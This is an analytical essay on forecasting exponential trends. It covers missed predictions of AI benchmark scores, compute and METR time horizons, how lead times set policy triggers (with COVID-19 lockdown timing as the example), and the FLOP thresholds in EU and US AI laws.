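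The way a team described past growth may also have affected its forecast. On a question about how efficiently developers could train image classifiers, one team called a 44-fold improvement in seven years "very hard to sustain". The same growth may sound less daunting when described as a doubling every 15 months. Another team extended the trend and projected a 382-fold improvement by 2024 and a 9,768-fold improvement by 2030.

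Small differences in growth rates can move a distant threshold by decades. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will transform the economy, meaning that world output in one year exceeds any earlier year's by more than 15%. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input. The superforecasters evidently doubted the model too, since they put the probability of such a transformation by 2070 at 3.75%, compared with 53% from the model using their inputs.

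### Solar power

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten at about the time they made their forecasts. One case comes from a chart by the energy researcher A.E. Hoekstra, which compares successive editions of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook with the solar power installed afterward. The agency repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing.

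Projecting constant installations means assuming that each year's installations will equal last year's. If they instead grow by 25% a year, for example, the projection for the fifth year is too low by a factor of about three, and the projected total for all five years is too low by a factor of about two.

In its defence, the agency doesn't call its main scenarios forecasts. They describe what would happen under the policies that governments have adopted or announced, so by design they leave out the support for solar power that governments kept adding. That could excuse errors in a few editions, but when the same method's results are wrong in the same direction for years, anyone using it to judge how soon solar power will reach some level should correct for the pattern.

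United Nations demographers have made a similar mistake with a falling trend. In countries where the birth rate was dropping steadily, they repeatedly and wrongly projected that the decline was about to ease. Birth rates can't fall below zero, so every decline must eventually flatten, and South Korea's may have done so last year. But that limit doesn't determine when a decline will flatten.

### Benchmark scores

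In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks a year ahead. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and that month a Google model reached 50.3%. The forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but too high on a test of how well image classifiers classify images altered to fool them.

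The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, as well as on the reading test QuALITY. In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's standing panel, LEAP, predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

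A model reached the panel's expected 2030 level about five years early. But the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five of 15 right about one time in 20. The question also counted the best score by any model, which makes a lucky result more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but their forecast was off by only a few problems.

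The AI Digest survey that produced the low revenue forecast was much more accurate on benchmarks. The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the starting scores that respondents originally saw.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
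| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

Some of this accuracy is luck. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of its seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% too high afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The announcement raised the best score to about 25%, but that was OpenAI's own measurement, and Epoch AI later measured o3 at closer to 19%.

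Most of the 421 respondents worked or studied in AI, few had more than five years' experience, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, though the difference wasn't significant. Belief in fast progress therefore doesn't seem to explain why the group did well.

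It probably mattered more that the survey asked about a single year and listed recent scores, which many respondents extrapolated. The Cybench forecasts, which missed by the most, support this. Instead of extrapolating, some of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, but the companies did publish them.

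### A compute trend that ended early

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is nearly twelvefold growth a year. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, cited the trend as a reason to take seriously the prospect of near-term human-level AI. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the trend could just as easily be evidence against it. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each extra unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would hit financial limits sooner.

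Suppose AI improves by 10 points a year on some scale, and developers can afford ten more doublings of compute. If compute doubles once a year, each doubling is worth 10 points, and AI gains 100 points before the money runs out. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, each doubling is worth less than three points, and the money runs out in under three years, after a gain of 28 points.

Garfinkel was right that the trend couldn't last. One team in the 2022 tournament calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on it. Extending the trend from GPT-3 would have meant a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by autumn 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August with about a fifth of that. Garfinkel had also thought progress would probably disappoint when growth slowed, but models kept improving as compute grew about fivefold a year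 and algorithms got better.

A trend in the largest training runs also may not hold for the next well-known model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. At fivefold growth a year, GPT-5 should have used more than twice as much training compute as GPT-4.5, but it reportedly used less, because OpenAI focused more on training a smaller model to reason. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is further evidence of this.

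### Exponential or S-curve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a widely debated forecast of AI progress. It is based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). They extended this trend to forecast that AI would handle month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

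*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. Kwa and colleagues had dismissed such a curve because their fit placed its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. The two teams had almost the same data but measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so an error of an hour counts the same for any model. As a result, the few newest models largely determine their curve, and the years in which horizons rose from seconds to minutes barely affect it.

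The S-curve in Ge and colleagues' preprint has its inflection point around June 2025, when METR's horizons were about two hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one levels off at about four hours. On 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the preprint, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above the curve's ceiling.

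The original exponential was also too low. Doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes gives just under five hours by February 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early-2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which yields 12.5 hours. This isn't an independent test, because by then forecasters could see that the trend had sped up.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training in reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one flattens, and that it levels off after the final one. In Alexander's similar account of airspeed records, propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody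 paid for the next technology.

The fitted two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. METR's public chart ended in May, so it can't show whether that flattening happened. The limited evidence from later months doesn't look like a plateau. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Ge and colleagues could reply that their forecast allowed for new breakthroughs, which is true but makes it consistent with almost any outcome.

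On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects S-curves because their left side looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't show that no ceiling is near. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later models that hadn't been used to fit them. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, but not on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, although one could have bent downwards.

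Statisticians have also questioned the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially but find that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

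By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then doubled every three and a half months to reach 12 hours with Opus 4.6. These later doublings were bigger steps than most of the earlier ones, so if the estimates are right, the acceleration is greater than it appears on METR's chart.

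### Extending one jump to the end of the year

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it gained about eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts this gain into a time horizon of 87 hours and then extrapolates, assuming the horizon keeps doubling every month. After seven more doublings, at the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years of work.

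The post counted seven months left in the year, when there were nearly nine. On its assumption, the answer should have been more than 18 years, so leaving out nearly two months cut the result to less than a third of the correct figure. The post calls the scenario unlikely, and its author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

The starting figure was also too high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had used the same index to predict a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%, while warning that one data point could be a fluke. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. At 80%, METR's figure was 4 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few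 tasks that long.

By the autumn, models' horizons were far short of several years. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd later estimated the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Five years of full-time work is at least 260 times as long. Solving one much longer problem wouldn't show that a model had a multi-year horizon, because horizons are measured by success rates over many tasks of similar length.

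Results on real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A straight line through each month's two success rates, on a scale like METR's, puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points, but the growth it shows is much slower than a doubling every month.

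Naam finds that, at 80% success, AI can do tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while estimates based on the index are more than 30 times as long. Some of the gap comes from whom METR timed, since experts who already know a project can be up to ten times faster. Naam also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, forecasts based on METR's chart will be further off each year. If the real-world and benchmark horizons grow at the same rate, even a hundredfold gap is only a fixed delay of about seven doublings.

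Sceptics about the speed of progress were wrong too. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected Anthropic to be speeding up so much. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was also getting harder to measure. That may make it harder for forecasters to learn from this year's errors than from those of 2022.

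### How long an unexplained trend will last

Alexander proposes assuming by default that a trend nobody understands well enough to model will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. He dates the current run of AI progress from 2019, so he expects it to last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The rule follows from assuming that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

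s / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when s equals t, so seven years is the median. The average is infinite under this formula because a few trends last extremely long.

By the same rule, OpenAI's compute trend, six years old in 2018, had a 25% chance of ending within two years. It did end at about that time, but an outcome with a 25% chance doesn't refute the rule. Ge and colleagues' S-curve was right only if the seven-year trend was ending just as they looked at it. The rule gives a trend of that age about a 7% chance of ending within the next six months.

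The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. Alexander's starting date of 2019 makes it seven years old, but the 3.5-month doubling in time horizons began only around 2024. Counting from 2024, the chance that the trend ends within two years is nearly one in two. The rule also covers any change in the trend, including a speedup. Something like that happened in 2024, when time horizons rose above the seven-month doubling line.

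In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mainly criticises people who say that all exponentials end but don't say when. He thinks they should either present a model of why growth will stop, with figures for data centres and algorithms, or accept the default. That seems right, but the same requirement applies to someone who extends a trend for ten years. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, and had little confidence even in that.

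### Telling bias from bad luck

A single low forecast is weak evidence of bias, since about half of all well-calibrated median forecasts should turn out too low. Several low forecasts are better evidence only if they are independent. Steinhardt's forecasters, the tournament and the LEAP panel were all predicting AI systems built with much the same methods during the same surge in spending, so one surprise about how well those methods work could have caused all their misses. The solar projections are stronger evidence of a systematic error, because the agency saw each result before it published the next edition.

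Another test is whether forecasters keep revising in the same direction. Someone who expects to bring a date forward next year should bring it forward now, so revisions to an unbiased forecast should be unpredictable. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models have also moved earlier. These shifts could mean that forecasters had long underestimated progress, or that they all responded to the same large piece of news. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check how well calibrated its forecasters are.

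Forecasters who guessed too high, by contrast, treated a short burst of unusually fast growth, such as Mythos Preview's jump in April 2026, as the new normal rate. Some AI Digest respondents did something similar after o3. Such a jump is often partly luck or catch-up, and the next model tends to fall back towards the older trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on that trend.

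## Why acting at the threshold is too late

A correct forecast of when a quantity will reach a threshold helps only if it leaves time to respond. Lead time is the time between deciding on a response and the response taking effect, and the quantity keeps growing throughout it. Legislators have to draft and pass a law before anyone can enforce it. A lockdown takes about two weeks to reduce hospital admissions, because the people who will need a bed next week already have the virus.

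### The lead-time formula

The time until a quantity reaches a threshold T is d × log₂(T/x), where x is the present level and d the doubling time. A response that takes L months has to start when that time equals L. Solving for x gives the trigger, the level at which someone has to set the response in motion:

trigger = T × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and a rule takes 24 months to draft, pass and bring into force. Compute doubles 4.6 times in those 24 months, a 25-fold increase, so lawmakers have to start when the largest models are at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the rule to be in force at the threshold. If they wait for the first model at 10²⁶, the rule takes effect when the largest models have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷.

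| Lead time | Trigger at fivefold growth a year | Trigger at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 months | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 months | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 36 months | 8.0 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |

Starting at 4% of the threshold looks premature to anyone who thinks a process at 4% has barely begun. A government that could act in 12 months instead of 24 could wait until compute reached 20%. Slow measurement means a government must start at a lower published figure, because the age of that figure adds to the lead time. If compute estimates come out three months late, a government with a 24-month lead time has to act when the published figure reaches 2.7 × 10²⁴.

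The same arithmetic applies to epidemics, which grow faster. If a region has 1,000 intensive-care beds, patients double every three days and a lockdown takes 14 days to work, patient numbers double 4.7 times before the lockdown has any effect. To avoid running out of beds, the region has to lock down by the time it has 39 patients in intensive care.

### From individual error to late policy

Teichman and Zamir describe two ways exponential growth bias can make governments act too late. Officials misjudge growth like everyone else. Even those who judge it correctly answer to voters who don't, so they may put off a costly measure until the public can see why it is necessary. Teichman and Zamir expect the delay to be longest for new or rare risks, which few people have experienced.

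Teichman and Zamir say that strong causal claims about exponential growth bias and the law are impossible. The experiments all tested individuals, whose answers are a poor guide to what a large administration will do, and nobody has yet separated the effect of officials' own errors from that of voters' errors. Teichman and Zamir present the pandemic and climate change as cases that fit the theory, and accept that other causes were at work in both.

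Better advice helps officials who misjudge growth but does little for those who fear the voters, so it matters which of the two effects is larger. The evidence on officials is mostly testimony, but there is some experimental evidence on voters. Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's estimates of coronavirus growth raised their support for restrictions.

Around 12 March 2020, Britain had 590 reported Covid-19 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people in Downing Street at the time could not grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every three days, 590 become about 75,000 in three weeks. Whitty said Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, was among those who had understood. Whitty was speaking more than three years later, and he had some reason to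 blame his listeners because it had been his job to get the message across. But psychologists have measured the same mistake since the 1970s.

### What a week was worth in early 2020

Several teams have estimated what would have happened if governments had acted earlier. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, fitted a transmission model to reported infections, deaths and movement data, then simulated the spring again with the same measures in place a week earlier. Alagoz, Sethi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Timing of and Adherence to Social Distancing Measures*, simulated contact and infection among individual residents of New York City and two areas of Wisconsin. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* modelled strict restrictions starting five days earlier or five days later.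 The British estimate comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

| Place | Change in timing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 days earlier | 52.6% fewer reported infections and 49.4% fewer reported deaths by 3 May |
| United States | 14 days earlier | 91% fewer of both |
| New York City | 7 days earlier | 41,366 confirmed cases by 31 May instead of 203,261 |
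| New York City | 7 days later | 1,407,600 confirmed cases |
| England | Lockdown 7 days earlier | about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July |
| Germany | 5 days earlier or later | at least a threefold difference in total cases |

Dawn reports the English figure as 48% of the first wave's deaths. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* is the source of the German figure. For the United States, the estimate for one week is about 602,000 cases and 32,000 deaths.

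If infections had been growing at a constant rate, each week of earlier action should have divided the American total by the same factor. In Pei and colleagues' estimates, the first week divides it by about two and the second by more than five. Infections were presumably growing much faster at the beginning of March than in the middle, perhaps because people had started to keep their distance before anyone ordered them to. *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers six countries, estimates that infections grew about 38% a day without any policy, or nearly tenfold a week.

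The researchers call their assumptions idealised. *COVID-19 Projections*, from the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, lists obstacles to acting earlier, including uncertainty, economic worries, logistics and a public that didn't yet see the danger. People might have obeyed an order on 8 March less than the same order on 15 March, which would have reduced the gain.

I would put less weight on the New York simulation than on the national estimate.

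Alagoz and colleagues calibrated their model on Dane County, Wisconsin, then adapted it to New York mainly by raising the number of close contacts per person to 20 a day, because the city is densely populated. In the preprint version, each infected New Yorker initially infects 6.68 others, twice the Dane County figure and just above the range of 1.5 to 6.5 that they cite from other research. In a model that starts with such fast spread, any delay will appear to add a great many cases. A week's delay multiplied cases by 3.4 in Dane County, compared with nearly seven in New York.

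Infections avoided by 3 May might only have been delayed. Most Americans were still susceptible, and the Columbia team expected a rebound once states relaxed their rules. But a delay of several months was valuable in 2020, because the first vaccines arrived in December.

Comparisons of what regions actually did give a weaker result. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders changed the time to the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day, although the effect was relatively strong in the regions that acted last. The date of the peak is a different outcome from the number of people infected, so this doesn't contradict the simulations, but it is a reason not to treat the simulated figures as measurements.

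### Why governments waited

None of these estimates explains why governments were late, and there are good explanations that have nothing to do with misjudging growth.

One reason is that UK officials didn't know how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames limited testing and poor surveillance, made worse by misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that Britain was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than the earlier estimate. If it was four times higher and cases doubled every three days, the epidemic was six days further along than officials had thought. In the BBC's *Between emergencies, you have to kind of elbow your way in*, Whitty compares working without fast and reliable data to "driving in the dark".

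The advisers also had the wrong growth rate. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, put the doubling time at five to six days in its minutes of 16 March, and an estimate of about three days seems to have entered official papers only on 20 March. Suppose a lockdown takes 14 days to work, and officials set the trigger for a doubling time of 5.5 days when the true one is three. They will act at 171 patients instead of 39, and the 1,000 beds will fill less than eight days later. So the wrong doubling time could have made a government about a week late even if nobody made a mistake about compounding.

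Imperial College's report on the catastrophic consequences of inaction probably did less to change Britain's course than Teichman and Zamir suggest. They write that the government was inclined to postpone its response until the report was published, and that a national lockdown followed. But according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, the government's modelling committee had warned on 2 March, two weeks before the report, of more than 500,000 deaths. On 10 March, Neil Ferguson of Imperial had also sent Downing Street a paper on the timing and triggering of measures. Officials did not learn how many people were already infected until the middle of the month. The Imperial report may have mattered a good deal, but it arrived together with that news.

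Cost and politics can also delay action. Teichman and Zamir report that New York's mayor kept the public schools open until the city's head of disease control threatened to step down. He had expert advice and didn't want to follow it, which could have been bias but could equally have been concern for working parents.

The autumn of 2020 is a rough test of whether understanding exponential growth is enough to make officials act in time. By then they had watched the epidemic double repeatedly, and Whitty agreed at the Inquiry that they had come to understand exponential growth fully, but they were late again. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry finds that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented England's second national lockdown, which began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions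 but did not start its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, a divided executive chose four weeks of restrictions when its advisers had recommended six.

Officials' failure to understand growth is unlikely to explain much of this second delay. Voters who underestimated growth may have contributed, but so may voters who understood it and were tired of restrictions. In March 2020, underestimating growth probably did contribute to the delay, though the data were bad enough to have caused much of it anyway.

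### When the growth rate is uncertain

The lead-time formula depends on the future growth rate, which nobody knows. Suppose compute is equally likely to grow fivefold or 2.5-fold a year. A response that takes 24 months has to start when compute reaches 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if growth is fivefold, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it is 2.5-fold. To be on time in both cases, officials have to start at the lower figure, and they will be ready 18 months early if growth is 2.5-fold.

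A more general method treats the crossing date as a distribution. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Forecasters have to estimate the drift from m past years, so for a forecast τ years ahead the error has a variance of about

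σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which adds up year after year. When Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from old data and compared them with later costs, the errors grew roughly as the theory predicted, once they allowed for correlation between successive shocks.

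The same model works for a rising quantity. Suppose compute now stands at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a drift of fivefold growth a year estimated from six years of data. Let σ be 0.5 on the natural-log scale, an illustrative value that means growth falls between threefold and eightfold in about two years out of three. The median date for reaching 10²⁶ FLOP is still 17 months away, but the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 12 to 25 months. The range extends further on the late side because slow growth delays a crossing by more than fast growth brings it forward.

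With this much uncertainty, officials who start a 24-month response at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP have only an even chance of finishing in time. For a 90% chance, they need to allow for 71-fold growth in 24 months instead of 25-fold, and start at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But starting then also makes them more likely to finish far too early.

| Trigger (FLOP) | Chance that compute has passed 10²⁶ when the response is ready | Chance that compute is still below 10²⁶ a year after that |
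|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 6% |
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 16% |
| 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 10% | 30% |
| 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 40% |

The right choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Planning to be ready one month later saves a month of unnecessary restrictions if compute hasn't crossed the threshold by then, and adds a month without protection if it has. The two balance when the chance of being late equals

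cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If acting a month late is nine times as bad as acting a month early, officials should accept a 10% chance of being late. If the two are equally bad, they should plan for the median date. When the quantity is still growing, each month of delay tends to be worse than the one before, which is a reason to start somewhat earlier still.

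### The case against early triggers

The table understates the risk of a false alarm because it assumes that growth continues at roughly the past rate, when the trend could instead stop. Compute would typically take 32 months to grow from a trigger of 1.4 × 10²⁴ to the threshold, and by Alexander's rule a seven-year-old trend has a 27% chance of ending within that time.

Teichman and Zamir think that responding swiftly and fiercely to every fast-growing phenomenon would be overly cautious. Early on, it is hard to tell whether growth is exponential, how much harm the phenomenon will do, or when it will level off. Early measures can also be wasted. A short lockdown that begins when almost nobody has had the virus leaves almost everyone still able to catch it.

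Waiting also gives officials time to learn. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* cites research in which it is sometimes best to hold a measure in reserve until more is known about the disease, but adds that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time for this. The argument for waiting is stronger for training compute. Compute doubles about as many times in growing from 4% of the threshold to the threshold as patient numbers do in the intensive-care example, but this takes two years instead of two weeks, so researchers can learn a lot in the meantime.

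A government can avoid much of the false-alarm problem by splitting its response into stages. Suppose it spends 18 of the 24 months drafting a rule, hiring staff and developing tests, and the last six bringing the rule into force. The preparation costs little, so it can start very early. Once it is complete, the government needs to make the expensive decision only six months ahead. With the same uncertainty as before, it can set the trigger for that decision at 2.8 × 10²⁵ instead of 1.4 × 10²⁴ and keep the chance of being late at 10%. The chance that the rule sits unused for a year or more falls from 30% to about 5%.

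Monitoring is the least burdensome stage. A duty to report training compute requires little work from a developer, so little is wasted if the danger never comes, and it replaces outsiders' rough estimates with the developer's own figures. Teichman and Zamir also recommend close monitoring because it improves forecasts as the data come in.

Reversible steps also limit the harm from a false alarm, if someone plans how to reverse them. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the first lockdown when they entered it.

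Acting early can also mean acting more mildly. The Inquiry thinks that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. In Scotland, quick and strict local measures that autumn slowed the growth in cases enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown. Teichman and Zamir worry that judges may strike down harsh measures against a handful of cases as disproportionate, overlooking that a gentler response could fail and end up restricting people more.

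### Leaving the judgement to models and committees

Teichman and Zamir's main proposal is to stop relying on intuition for these judgements and give a larger role to experts who use data, mathematical models and software. They have some evidence that this would help. In April 2020 researchers asked experts and members of the public how many COVID-19 cases the United Kingdom would have by the end of the year. The median estimate was 4 million among experts and 250,000 among the public, and the actual number was about 6.4 million. The experts' estimate was too low by a factor of 1.6 and the public's by a factor of 26.

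Experts can't make the decision, because a lockdown or an energy policy trades one group's interests against another's. Teichman and Zamir offer Britain's Climate Change Committee as a model. A 2008 act set it up to advise on long-term emissions targets and on a "carbon budget" for each five-year period. Ministers still decide, but after the committee's specialists have published their advice. Courts can also push a slow government to act, as the German constitutional court and the Dutch supreme court did when they ordered cuts in carbon emissions.

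A model given the wrong growth rate will compound it correctly and still produce a wrong forecast. Small differences in assumptions can produce very different forecasts, and Teichman and Zamir acknowledge that modellers' biases can shape those assumptions. According to Eastern Eye, Johnson listened to his scientists in early 2020, but they were slow to sound the alarm. A committee would have done better with a published range of doubling times and a trigger based on the shortest.

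Somebody also has to tell the committee what the threshold is. A trigger depends on T, the lead time and the acceptable risk of acting too late. How much risk to accept is a political choice that ministers can make before a crisis, while experts track the present level and the growth rate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry praises the quality and speed of SAGE's advice but finds that the advice was less effective than it could have been, partly because the government never clearly stated its objectives.

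## Compute thresholds in law

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP. The European Union set this threshold at 10²⁵, while in the United States, federal policy and then state law set it at 10²⁶. Developers have kept using more compute while the thresholds have not changed, so a threshold that excluded every existing model in 2023 may now cover dozens. The thresholds can also miss capable models, because developers have learned to build stronger models with less compute.

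### Two numbers from late 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model they trained, or intended to train, with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order gave no reason for either number. GPT-4, the largest model known at the time, had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so every known general-purpose model was below the threshold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a developer starting from GPT-4's level would reach the threshold in a year.

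EU negotiators agreed on their AI Act that December. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission explained that this threshold would capture the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The drafters had therefore set it just below particular models, whereas the American threshold, chosen within weeks of it, was above every model at the time.

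In January 2025 the US Commerce Department used 10²⁶ again in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that covered the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models above that threshold. The framework exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so in practice the threshold would have risen as open models improved. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the department dropped the framework in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

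The number remains in state law, and there is good evidence that state drafters took it from the order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the order inspired the high training threshold in many American bills. The phrase quoted above from Biden's order also appears word for word in two California bills, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

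SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

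New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, plus a condition that the compute had cost more than $100 million. That version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, saying it built on California's framework to create a common benchmark. Amendments she had negotiated replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

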